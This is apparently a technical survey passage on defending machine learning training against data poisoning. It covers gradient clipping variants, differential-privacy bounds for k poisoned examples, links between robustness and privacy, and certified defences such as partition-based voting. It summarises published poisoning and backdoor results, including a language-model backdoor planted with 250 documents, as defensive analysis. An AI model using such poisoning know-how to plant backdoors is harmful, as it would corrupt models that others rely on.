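A two-class linear classifier shows how clipping differs from the robust losses for wrong labels. Under cross-entropy, if the model gives probability p to the recorded label of an example with input x, the gradient with respect to the score has size 1 − p. Clipping the example's weight gradient to norm C caps this size at C/|x|. If the cap is 0.3, a mislabelled example with p = 0.01 keeps a score gradient of size 0.3, as does a rare but correct example with the same p. Generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 would reduce both to 0.039. Clipping therefore gives weaker protection against wrong labels but does less harm to rare examples. It has no effect on a poisoned example that the model already fits with p = 0.9,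 because the score gradient has size 0.1, which is below the cap.

With three or more classes, clipping no longer corresponds to any loss. Song and colleagues proved this for cross-entropy on linear scores and extended it to common neural networks. If such a loss existed, its gradient would point in the same direction as that of cross-entropy wherever clipping applies. The loss could then depend only on the value of the cross-entropy, and so could the clipping factor. But when an example's label has probability 0.2, the cross-entropy is the same whether the remaining 0.8 lies on one wrong class or is split evenly between two, while the gradient is about 15% longer in the first case, so clipping shrinks it more. Theorems about robust losses therefore don't automatically carry over to neural networks trained with clipping.

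### How label noise can defeat clipping

Training on a Huber-like loss doesn't guarantee tolerance of random label noise, even for linear models. In *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) studied a version that caps the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score. They proved that for some linearly separable datasets, the best linear classifier under this loss does no better than guessing once the labels carry uniform noise. The loss is still convex, so enough wrong labels in unfortunate places can outweigh the clean ones.

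They proposed instead capping the slope of cross-entropy with respect to p, which is 1/p in size. With that slope capped at τ, the pull on the score becomes τp(1 − p) when p is below 1/τ and remains 1 − p above it. With τ = 2 and p = 0.01, the pull is 0.02, the same as under mean absolute error. They proved that, with this partly linear loss, the harm from uniform noise stays below a fixed limit but doesn't disappear.

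In a simulation based on one of the difficult datasets, with 45% of the labels flipped, the usual logistic loss and its capped version both performed badly, while the partly linear loss often separated the classes almost perfectly. Menon and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with uniform label noise. The table gives their test accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Loss | Clean | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise |
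|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.4 | 72.4 | 61.4 | 40.6 |
| Cross-entropy with clipping | 88.3 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 44.2 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 91.7 | 88.4 | 80.8 | 60.0 |
| Partly linear cross-entropy | 91.6 | 88.6 | 83.6 | 72.2 |

Clipping helped only at the highest noise rate and made results about four points worse at the others. This is weak evidence about DP-SGD, because the experiment clipped the average gradient of each batch and used a very low threshold of 0.1. Menon and colleagues also say that their worst case uses a specially built dataset, and that such a severe failure is unlikely with real data and nonlinear models.

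### Clipping the whole batch

Developers of language models routinely clip gradients, and *GradPower* (2025) calls this a standard technique for keeping pretraining stable. But they usually clip the average gradient of the batch, which limits the size of each step without limiting any one example's share of it.

Early in training, the batch of 99 clean gradients and one poisoned gradient has an average of length 0.995. A whole-batch threshold of 1, which is a common choice, would not change it, and the poisoned gradient would supply half the update. If the poisoned gradient had length 500, the average would have length of about 5.5, and clipping would scale it down to 1. The poisoned gradient would then make up 91% of the update, and the clean examples' contribution would fall from 0.495 to 0.09. With whole-batch clipping, a single example can therefore contribute almost the entire step,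 up to length C, whereas per-example clipping limits its contribution to C/B.

Whole-batch clipping rarely changes a training step. In the pretraining run documented in *OPEN-1B* (2026), clipping at a threshold of 1.0 changed only 0.16% of steps after the warm-up period. The run also skipped any step where the average gradient had a norm above 5, which happened for just two batches. A poisoned document that produces an ordinary gradient would trigger neither rule.

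Whole-batch clipping does help against sudden, enormous gradients. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes experiments that injected hardware faults into training. Without clipping, a single corrupted gradient stalled training permanently. Clipping let training continue, but the loss still jumped after each fault. The paper adds that optimisers such as Adam, which carry information from earlier gradients into later steps, can amplify the damage. The kC/B bound does not cover this amplification, because it limits only the change in the average gradient.

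### Variants that change the bound

Per-example clipping may be useful even without the noise. In *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, Nobile and Grohs (2026) used it to train AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100 and reached 64.6% test accuracy, compared with 58.8% for whole-batch clipping and 58.0% for no clipping. They suggest that a few examples with very large gradients had been hindering training. Per-example clipping made training take about 1.3 times as long, and on GPT-2, a small language model, the extra time outweighed the gains.

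Their theory uses a threshold that rises within each batch, from α for the first example to αB^(1/β) for the last, where β is at most 2. With β = 2 and a batch of 100, the last example's gradient can have a length of up to 10α, so one added example can contribute up to 0.1α to the average, compared with 0.01α under a constant threshold of α. In their experiments on real data, a constant threshold seemed to work better.

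Large batches often don't fit in memory, so programs process them in pieces and add up the results. Nobile and Grohs also tested clipping each piece separately, a compromise between per-example and whole-batch clipping that takes less computation than per-example clipping. For GPT-2, they used 64 pieces of eight text sequences each. This slightly improved the final loss at all three learning rates they tried, with almost no extra computation. If C caps the average gradient of each piece, replacing one sequence can change the overall average by at most 2C/64, compared with 2C/512 for per-example clipping and 2C for whole-batch clipping. But an attacker who gets one sequence into every piece can again affect the whole update.

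Developers can also clip each layer of a network separately, as Abadi and colleagues describe. If each of m layers has the same clipping threshold C, an example's full gradient can be as long as C√m, so with four layers the cap is 2C.

Another variant, centred clipping, limits each gradient's distance from a reference gradient v to a radius τ. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proposes it for training in which many computers send gradients and some of them are malicious. If the clean gradients all have length 0.5 and v matches them, τ can be as small as 0.1 without affecting them. One poisoned gradient in a batch of 100 then moves the average by at most 0.001, compared with 0.01 for ordinary clipping at C = 1. This benefit depends on v being close to the clean gradients. An attacker might shift v slightly at each of many steps, and the method uses momentum,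 a running average of past gradients, to counter such attacks.

Choosing the threshold is a problem for all of these methods. In experiments on the same kind of shared training, *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) found that the best fixed threshold depended on the attack, the number of malicious participants and how much the honest participants' data differed. A defender can't know the attack in advance, which is a reason to adjust the threshold based on the gradients. In the late batch of 99 clean examples, setting C to the median gradient length would lower it to 0.01 and cut the poison's share from 50% to 1%. An attacker would need about half the batch to control that median. But a threshold computed from the training data contains information about that data, so a private version has to add noise to the threshold as well.

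## What differential privacy guarantees when k examples are changed

Clipping limits how far k poisoned examples can move the model in a single training step, but not over the whole of training. Differential privacy also limits their effect on the finished model, but only by bounding how much they can change the probability of any training outcome.

### The definition

Write M(D) for the model that a randomised training method produces from a dataset D. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

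P(M(D′) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D) is in S) + δ

for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and for every set S of possible models. S can stand for anything that someone could check about a model, such as "lets this email through the spam filter" or "writes gibberish after this phrase". If an outcome has a probability of 1% on the original data and δ is negligible, changing one example can raise it to at most 1.1% when ε = 0.1 and 2.7% when ε = 1. When ε = 8 the factor e^ε is 2,981, so the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out.

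The term δ allows for rare events in which the factor fails. A method with δ = 0 satisfies pure differential privacy. The definition also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits how far a probability can fall or rise.

The definition suits the standard threat model for poisoning because it holds for every dataset and every replacement example. It therefore covers an attacker who knows all the data and the training method, but not the random numbers drawn during training. Unlike a guarantee about average loss, it also covers backdoors, because S can include any behaviour on any input. Further training on separate clean data can't weaken the guarantee.

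However, the definition doesn't require the model to be accurate. A program that ignores its data and outputs random parameters is private with ε = 0. The bound is also relative to the private method's own behaviour on clean data, which may be worse than that of ordinary training.

### From one example to k

To get from the clean dataset to the poisoned one, change the examples one at a time. Let p be the probability of the attacker's outcome on clean data. After one change it is at most e^ε p + δ. The second change multiplies this by e^ε and adds δ again, which gives at most e^(2ε) p + (1 + e^ε)δ. After k changes the probability is at most

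e^(kε) p + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

Under group privacy, changing k examples can raise an outcome's probability to at most e^(kε) times its probability on clean data, plus a δ term that also grows exponentially in k. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the δ term is 0.13 at k = 10 and 0.95 at k = 12. From k = 13 it exceeds 1, so the bound no longer limits the probability of any outcome, even one that never occurs on clean data.

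Some definitions of differential privacy compare datasets that differ by one added or removed example. Replacing an example then counts as two changes, so an attacker who replaces 12 clean examples has made 24 changes.

### The attacker's expected cost

Attackers often care about degree as well as plain success or failure. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, therefore give each model θ a cost C(θ) ≥ 0, which is low when the model does what the attacker wants. The cost could be half the squared distance between the model's parameters and a target that the attacker has chosen. Let J(D) be the average of C(M(D)) over the randomness of training. For pure differential privacy, they prove that a dataset D̃ with k changed examples satisfies

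J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) J(D)

The proof uses the fact that the average of a nonnegative quantity equals the area under its tail probabilities:

J(D) = ∫ P(C(M(D)) > a) da, for a from 0 to infinity

For any fixed a, let S be the set of models with a cost above a. If D̃ differs from D in one example, then by the definition of differential privacy, the probability that training on D gives a model in S is at most e^ε times the probability for D̃. Integrating over a gives J(D) ≤ e^ε J(D̃). Applying this argument once for each of the k changed examples gives the theorem.

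To reduce the expected cost by a factor of τ, the attacker must therefore change at least (ln τ)/ε examples, rounded up. A tenfold reduction requires at least 24 examples at ε = 0.1, three at ε = 1 and one at ε = 8, and a real attack may need many more.

Likewise, an attacker who wants to cause harm, for example by raising the loss on certain inputs, can multiply the expected loss by at most e^(kε) with k changes.

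Under pure differential privacy, the attacker can never bring a positive expected cost down to zero. With δ above zero, the theorem is weaker and requires the cost to have a maximum. For example, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and a clean cost of half the maximum, the lower bound on the expected cost reaches zero at 12 changed examples for ε = 1 and at 86 for ε = 0.1.

### Attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues also attacked two private training methods for linear models, both simpler than DP-SGD. Objective perturbation adds a random linear term to the loss before minimising it. Output perturbation minimises the usual loss and then adds noise to the parameters. The attack altered up to k training examples while keeping their values within the normal range.

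In one set of tests, Ma and colleagues used 317 artificial points with two features and ε = 0.1. When the attacker wanted to move the parameters to a target, altering ten points gave an expected cost of 3.43, which they describe as no significant reduction. Altering all 317 reduced it to 1.20. Between k = 10 and k = 317, the expected cost fell by a factor of about three, while the theorem's lower bound fell by a factor of about 20 trillion.

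They suggest two reasons for this gap. The theorem uses only the privacy guarantee, not the details of how the learner works, and a better attack might exist. The noise probably contributes too, because it scatters the parameters around the target whatever data the attacker supplies, which adds to the cost. The true danger lies between what the attack achieved and what the theorem permits, but for large k that range is too wide to be of much use.

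The attack also worked on real data. One experiment used the records of 310 orthopaedic patients, and the attacker wanted the model to classify ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal. With ε = 0.1 and up to 100 altered records, the expected loss on the attacker's labels fell below 0.69, the loss of a coin flip, for both training methods. In another experiment, with data on 1,598 red wines and ε = 1, altering 100 records made the model rate one poor wine much more highly. The theorem permits this result, since at k = 100 and ε = 1 it would allow the expected loss to fall by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. On the artificial data, the attack became more effective when the researchers kept k at 100 and raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5.

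### How quickly the guarantee runs out

The table gives the factor e^(kε) by which k changed examples could multiply the probability of an outcome.

| ε | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 25 | k = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.28 | 12.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 12.2 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1 | 2.72 | 148 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁰⁸ |
| 8 | 2,981 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 4 × 10⁸⁶⁸ |

Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to implant a backdoor in every model size they tested. Keeping the factor below 10 for that many documents requires an ε of about 0.009. With the DP-SGD settings for which Abadi and colleagues calculated an ε of 1.26, the factor exceeds 10 once two examples are changed.

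A factor of 10 may be too strict a standard for a very unlikely outcome. Suppose a model trained on clean data would show the backdoor with probability 10⁻¹². The factor can then reach 10¹⁰ before the bound rises to 1%, which for k = 250 allows an ε of about 0.09. The δ term must also stay small, which here requires a δ of about 10⁻¹³. The defender would also need a reason to believe the 10⁻¹² figure, since no one can confirm it by training the model repeatedly.

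### A tighter bound for Gaussian noise

The two parameters ε and δ describe only roughly how much privacy Gaussian noise provides. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) uses a single parameter, μ, instead. Suppose an observer sees the trained model and tries to tell which of two datasets, differing in one record, produced it. Training is μ-Gaussian private if this is at least as hard as telling whether a single number was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1.

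For poisoning, picture the attacker's outcome as the part of the bell curve above some cutoff. On clean data this tail has area p. Changing one example can at most shift the curve towards the cutoff by μ, and changing k examples can shift it by at most kμ. The trade-off formula in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) then gives an upper limit on the new probability:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + kμ)

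where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z. The linear growth in k is a basic property of Gaussian privacy, which *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) also uses.

A method with μ = 0.1 satisfies the usual definition with δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε of about 0.34. The table applies both bounds to an outcome with p = 1%.

| k | Gaussian bound | Group privacy from (ε, δ) |
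|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 30% |
| 25 | 57% | no limit |
| 50 | 99.6% | no limit |

The generic bound is looser because it must hold for every method with the same ε and δ, including methods that behave worse than Gaussian noise. *Log-Concave and Multivariate Canonical Noise Distributions for Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that, for group privacy in general, the standard bound need not be the tightest for a particular method.

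Gaussian privacy applies to DP-SGD because the combined guarantee of many small private steps approaches the Gaussian form, as Dong and colleagues prove. In the linear calculation for DP-SGD, one example shifted the result by q√T/σ standard deviations, which is roughly μ. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, this is 0.25, so ten examples can raise the probability of an outcome from 1% to 57%. Keeping that probability below 10% against 250 examples would require a μ of about 0.0042, which means a noise multiplier σ of about 240. The Gaussian form therefore helps with a handful of poisoned examples, but the guarantee is still too weak to be useful at k = 250.

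### What counts as one example

All these bounds depend on the number of changed records, and the developer decides what a record is. Language model training usually cuts text into sequences of fixed length and clips the gradient of each sequence, so one document may count as several records. The 250 poisoned documents held about 420,000 tokens. At 512 tokens per sequence they would make at least 820 records, and keeping the factor below 10 would require an ε of 0.0028 or less.

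A developer can instead protect whole documents, or everything one user contributed. When phones or hospitals train on their own data and send in only their updates, developers usually protect each client, meaning one phone or one hospital with all its data. The program then has to clip the combined contribution of each document, user or client. If it clipped each example separately, a user with 50 examples in a batch could still contribute up to 50C.

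Whether ε applies per example or per user matters most when one person supplies many examples. Suppose an attacker uploads 50 documents from one account, and each document counts as one example. With ε = 0.1 per example, k is 50 and the factor is e⁵, or about 148. With ε = 0.1 per user, k is 1 and the factor is about 1.11. A small ε per example can therefore give almost no protection against someone who contributes many examples.

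User-level protection also restricts honest users, since someone with 50 useful documents has to fit them all under one cap. It also depends on knowing who wrote each document. If the attacker opens 50 accounts, k is 50 again. Developers who collect text from the public web usually can't tell whether 250 pages come from one author or from 250, so they have no reliable way to define a user.

### Why a private estimator is also robust

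Robust statistics and differential privacy both require that changing a few records has little effect on the result. Dwork and Lei pointed out this connection in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (2009), and later work showed to what extent each property implies the other.

One direction needs only group privacy. Suppose that a private estimator misses the true value by more than some error α with probability at most β on clean data. Take this failure as the outcome S. After k changes its probability is at most e^(kε)β if δ = 0, and this stays below 1 as long as k is less than

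log(1/β)/ε

With ε = 1 and β = 1%, the failure probability is at most 7% after two changes and 55% after four. After five, the bound gives no protection. With β = 10⁻⁶, the failure probability is at most 2% after ten changes and 44% after thirteen, so an estimator that fails ten thousand times less often tolerates only about nine more changes.

Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, asked when this argument covers a constant fraction of the data, which is what robust statistics usually aims for. Tolerating changes to 1% of 10,000 readings at ε = 1 requires β below e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. In general, both β and δ have to shrink exponentially with n, because the failure probability after k changes is at most e^(kε)(β + kδ). Privacy researchers usually let δ shrink only as a power of n.

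Running a randomised method several times and combining the answers, a common way to make it more reliable, doesn't help here. With m runs, log(1/β) grows at most in proportion to m, but the total privacy parameter also rises from ε to mε, so their ratio doesn't improve.

Even so, the best private estimators for many standard problems do fail this rarely. Ignoring constants, estimating the mean of normal data to within α takes at least log(1/β)/(αε) readings. With n readings, log(1/β)/ε is therefore at most about αn, so an estimator that reaches this limit tolerates a corrupted fraction of about α. This matches the earlier result for the median, whose error is of the same order as the corrupted fraction.

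The estimators that reach the limit are often too slow to run. Fast private methods usually fail more often, so their guaranteed robustness is weaker. *Robust and Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2021) warns that privacy may not ensure robustness when the data have many features, because poisoned examples can then shift the mean without being obvious outliers.

Georgiev and Hopkins also use the argument in reverse, to show that some problems are hard to solve privately. Suppose a test must decide whether normally distributed data with d features are uncorrelated with unit variance or differ substantially from that. Without corruption or privacy, it is enough to have a number of samples proportional to d. If an attacker may corrupt a constant fraction of them, the number needed grows with d². A private test with a small enough failure probability is automatically robust, so it also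 needs about d² samples. With 1,000 features, that is a million samples rather than a thousand, ignoring constant factors.

### Why robustness alone doesn't give privacy

In the earlier example of the readings 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, one changed reading moves the median from 0 to 100, so anyone who sees the exact median learns something about that reading. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons why a robust estimator may not be private. Privacy has to hold for every dataset, while a robust estimator only has to work on data from a reasonable distribution. Privacy also has to hide ordinary readings, whereas robustness is mainly about outliers.

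*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* explains that robustness requires the estimates to be close, while privacy has the stronger requirement that the probabilities of all possible estimates be close. However, privacy mostly concerns a change to one record, while robust methods often tolerate changes to a constant fraction of the records.

Dwork and Lei handled fragile datasets with a procedure called propose-test-release. It proposes a limit on how far one change could move the estimate, then uses a noisy test to check whether the data are far enough from any dataset that would break the limit. If the data pass, it releases the estimate with noise scaled to that limit. Otherwise, it releases nothing. The procedure works with many robust estimators, but its error can be larger than necessary by a factor of about 1/ε.

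### How to turn a robust estimator into a private one

Two groups independently analysed a more accurate general conversion: Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, and Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*. For every possible answer t, count how many readings someone would have to change before the robust estimator gives t. Call this number len(t). Then choose an answer at random with probability proportional to

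e^(−ε · len(t)/2)

This mechanism is private for any starting estimator. Changing one reading changes every len(t) by at most 1, so each weight changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and so does the sum of the weights. Each probability is a weight divided by that sum, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

Robustness makes the answer accurate. Suppose 33 of 99 instruments read 9, 33 read 10 and 33 read 11, and the answer must be a whole number from 0 to 100. The median is 10. Moving it to 9 or 11 takes changes to 17 readings, and moving it to any other number takes changes to 50. With ε = 1, the weights are 1 for the answer 10, e^(−8.5) for 9 and for 11, and e^(−25) for each of the other 98 numbers. The method therefore returns 10 with probability 99.96%.

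The mean of these readings is also 10, but changing one reading can move it to any other value, so len(t) is 1 for every answer t other than 10. Applied to the mean, the same method would return 10 only 1.6% of the time.

Since answers that take few changes are the likely ones, the private estimate is accurate if the robust estimator stays accurate after a moderate number of changes. Asi and colleagues show how many it has to tolerate. For d parameters within a distance R of zero, with the search done at a resolution of α₀, the number is

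2[d log(R/α₀ + 1) + log(1/β)]/ε

With one parameter, R/α₀ = 1,000, β = 1% and ε = 1, the robust estimator must tolerate 23 changed readings. With 1,000 parameters it must tolerate about 13,800, and with a million parameters nearly 14 million. The general theorem is therefore of little use for a large neural network unless the dataset is larger still and there is a robust way to train on it.

Pure privacy also requires the parameters to lie in a bounded range, because the weights could otherwise sum to infinity. Hopkins and colleagues remove this restriction by allowing δ above zero, but the robust estimator must then meet a stricter condition. On every dataset, it must either give no answer or give one that moves by no more than a set distance when a limited fraction of the data changes, unless the changed data produces no answer.

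The conversion is usually far too slow to run, since computing len(t) can mean searching over every possible altered dataset. Hopkins and colleagues found efficient versions for some problems, including learning a high-dimensional normal distribution, by using robust estimators that a computer can calculate by solving a convex problem. Their general analysis can also require more data than necessary. For example, when every coordinate of a mean has to be accurate, privacy requires extra readings, some for the desired accuracy and some to cover the range of possible means. In the general analysis, both amounts grow in proportion to d. A closer analysis reduces the growth of the amount needed for accuracy to about d^(2/3), but doesn't change the amount needed to cover the range.

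### When the two problems have the same answer

Asi and colleagues combine both directions into an equivalence for a single bounded quantity. The smallest error possible under ε-differential privacy equals, up to a constant factor, the smallest error possible when an attacker corrupts about log(n)/ε of the n readings. The two errors may have somewhat different failure probabilities, both of which shrink as a power of n. The result assumes that ε is well above log(n)/n and that the error without privacy doesn't shrink faster than some power of n.

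With d parameters, the two errors can differ by a factor of roughly d, so the equivalence is close for the mean of one measurement but gives little information about a model with billions of weights. It also applies to the best possible estimators, so a particular private method may be much less robust than the best one.

Researchers have since used the two conversions for problems other than estimating a fixed parameter. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) observes that the robust-to-private results also hold when the target is a function of the input data. It uses these results to build private estimators, and uses Georgiev and Hopkins's private-to-robust conversion to prove limits on what fast private algorithms can achieve.

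## Certificates for individual predictions

Differential privacy limits the probability of every outcome an attacker might want. Someone who relies on a classifier often has a narrower concern, such as whether poisoning could have changed the answer for a particular email or medical scan. A certificate proves that a given prediction stays the same under any attack that changes at most k training examples.

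### What a certificate proves

A defence that limits the average harm from an attack may still fail completely on a few inputs. If an attack can raise a spam filter's error rate on 1,000 emails by at most one percentage point, it may still change the answers for ten emails of the attacker's choice. The theorem of Ma and colleagues has a similar limitation, because it bounds the attacker's average cost over the randomness of training. A certificate applies to a single input and guarantees that the attack cannot change the prediction for it. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) draw the same distinction between their certificates and an earlier "certified defence" that guaranteed only overall accuracy.

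The developer has only the possibly poisoned dataset, but that is enough to certify a prediction. If no set of up to k changes to that dataset would alter the prediction, then undoing an attack of up to k changes wouldn't alter it either. The clean data would therefore have given the same prediction.

A certified prediction may still be wrong. For example, a filter that labels every email as spam qualifies for a certificate at any k, because its predictions never change. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at k, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified for k changes. This measure allows for a separate attack on each test input, so accuracy after training on any single poisoned dataset will usually be higher.

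In most of this work, a change means adding or removing one example, so altering an example counts as two.

### A vote among private models

One way to obtain certificates is to train with DP-SGD many times:

1. Train many models on the same data, drawing new batches and new noise for each.
2. Let every model vote on the test input, and return the answer with the most votes.
3. From the vote counts, compute a lower confidence bound on the winner's true share and an upper bound on the runner-up's. The true share is the probability that one more model would give that answer.
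4. Use the privacy analysis to bound how far k changes could lower the first share and raise the second. If the winner would stay ahead, issue the certificate.

Some approximate arithmetic shows what this can achieve. Take 50,000 examples, batches of 128, eight passes through the data and a noise multiplier σ of 4. Each example enters a batch with probability q = 0.00256, and training takes T = 3,125 steps. The Gaussian privacy parameter is then

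μ ≈ q√T/σ ≈ 0.036

In a two-class problem where the winner has a 90% share, the runner-up has 10%. The Gaussian bound limits the runner-up's share after k changes to at most Φ(−1.28 + 0.036k), which reaches 50% just before k = 36. The prediction therefore survives about 35 additions or removals, or about 17 altered examples.

A real ensemble has to estimate the share. The table shows how the result depends on the number of models when the lower bound has to hold with 99.9% confidence.

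| Votes for the winner | Lower bound on its share | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 78% | 21 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 87% | 31 |
| 9,000 of 10,000 | 89% | 34 |

Training more models makes the estimate more precise but can't raise k above 35, because that limit comes from the 90% share and the privacy of a single training run.

The certificate covers the ensemble's vote, not the individual models. In the example, 35 changes could reduce the probability that a single model gives the winning answer from 90% to about 51%. A developer who trains and deploys a single model therefore has only the weaker bound on probability. To use the certificate, the developer has to keep the whole ensemble and run it for each prediction.

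Since q = B/n and T = En/B, where E is the number of passes, the formula for μ simplifies to √(EB/n)/σ. Quadrupling the dataset therefore doubles the number of changes tolerated at a 90% vote share, but halves the tolerated fraction of the data. With the same batch size, number of passes and vote share, tolerating 250 changes would take about 2.4 million examples. If the batch size grows in proportion to the dataset, as it may in practice, k does not change.

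### Counting the poisoned examples in each batch

The number of changes certified also depends on how precisely the analysis accounts for the noise. With δ = 10⁻⁵, a μ of 0.036 corresponds to an ε of about 0.11. The generic group privacy bound for this ε and δ would certify only 14 changes in the example instead of 35.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, analysed DP-SGD's sampling and noise directly to obtain guarantees reportedly more than twice as large as earlier ones. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, found an error in that analysis. The 2023 proof accounted for the greater chance that at least one of the k examples is in the batch, but limited their combined shift to C, the cap for one example, instead of kC.

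The objection looks sound, since several poisoned examples can land in one batch. The reported doubling is therefore unreliable until someone recalculates it. Saxena and colleagues give a simple correction that assumes the full shift of kC whenever a batch contains any poisoned examples. This is safe but very cautious, because most such batches contain only one. With k = 35 and q = 0.00256, 8.6% of batches contain at least one poisoned example, and 96% of those contain exactly one.

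Their main method instead weights each possible number of poisoned examples by its probability. It summarises the result as a privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. Write δ(ε) for the profile under k changes, p₁ for the lower bound on the winner's share and p₂ for the upper bound on the runner-up's. Rearranging the definition of differential privacy shows that after the attack

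- the winner's share is at least e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε))
- the combined share of all answers except the runner-up is at least e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε))

Both bounds hold for every ε, so for each bound the program picks the ε that makes it largest. If the two maxima add up to more than 1, the winner stays ahead. The program repeats this check for every split of the k changes into additions and removals. This takes k + 1 calculations and gives a tighter answer than using a single profile for all splits.

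Saxena and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using σ = 3, a clipping norm of 1 and batches of 128. They report higher certified accuracy than the earlier type of analysis gives. They observe that at these settings each step behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise, which supports the rough arithmetic above. By that arithmetic, a prediction with 90% of the vote after eight passes withstands about 26 changes on CIFAR-10 and 29 on MNIST. Longer training weakens the certificates because the poisoned examples can affect the model on every pass. At 15 passes, the figure for CIFAR-10 would be 19 if the vote share stayed the same.

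### One example, one vote

Deep Partition Aggregation, from Levine and Feizi, splits the training set into N separate parts, trains one model on each, and predicts the class with the most votes. It needs no noise or privacy analysis. Adding or removing an example changes one part, so it can change at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. The prediction therefore stays the same for up to half as many changes as the gap, less a small adjustment for ties. If 100 models vote 90 to 10, the gap is 80, and it would take about 40 added or removed examples to change the prediction.

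The proof requires that an attacker can influence at most one part with one example. Levine and Feizi assign each image to a part using only its own content (in practice, the sum of its pixel values), so adding one image never moves another to a different part. They also sort the images and fix the random seed before training, which makes each model depend only on the contents of its part. An altered image may leave one part and enter another, so it counts as two changes. The certificate is exact and has no confidence level.

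In the table, the column for changes survived gives the k at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Models (N) | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
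| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

No certificate can exceed N/2, so tolerating more changes takes more models, which leaves each one less data to learn from. The models can still learn something useful from 20 images on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where raising N from 50 to 250 reduces both accuracy and k.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs m clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of n examples can tolerate only about n/m poisoned ones, whatever the defence. If this is true, partitioning with the most efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible result, and better certificates must come mainly from learners that need fewer examples.

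An attacker who can change only labels is much easier to resist, because every model can learn visual features from all the images without using their labels. Levine and Feizi's version for this case gives each model only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the predictions for half of the test images were certified against 392 flipped labels, and the vote was 89.0% accurate on clean data. The certificate covers a dishonest labelling contractor, but not somebody who can upload new images.

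Later methods refine the vote. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) use each example to train several models, and assign the examples so that the certificates still improve. In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) add a second round of voting between the two leading answers and report larger certificates than either earlier method.

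### Partitioning compared with private training

Saxena and colleagues also describe partitioning as a random choice of one model out of N. Each change then moves the vote share by at most 1/N, however large the share is. Under DP-SGD, a change has a larger effect on a share near 50% than on one near 100%. The table compares the two methods for a two-class problem, using the earlier DP-SGD settings (σ = 4) and 100 parts for partitioning. It treats the shares as exact and ignores ties.

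| Winner's share | Changes survived, DP-SGD | Changes survived, 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7 | 10 |
| 80% | 23 | 30 |
| 90% | 35 | 40 |
| 99% | 65 | 49 |

Partitioning does better when a moderate share of the models predict the same class, and private training does better when nearly all of them do. But the two methods won't produce the same share for the same image. Each partitioned model trains on only 500 of the 50,000 examples, while each private model trains on all of them with heavy noise, and which of these loses more votes depends on the task. Confidence bounds also reduce the DP-SGD figures. Even if 100 private models all predicted the same class, the lower bound on their share would be about 93%, which certifies only 41 changes.

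### When the attacker also alters the test input

Partitioning gives some protection against backdoors, because a certificate for an input containing the trigger shows that k poisoned examples haven't changed the vote on it. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, this stops the backdoor only if the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. A patch that covers half a road sign, for example, may cause an error without any poisoning.

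A joint certificate covers both the poisoning and the trigger. It guarantees that the answer for the original input stays the same when the attacker makes k changes to the training data and alters the input by up to some length, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. Saxena and colleagues obtain joint certificates by also adding Gaussian noise to the test input and combining the privacy profiles of training and prediction.

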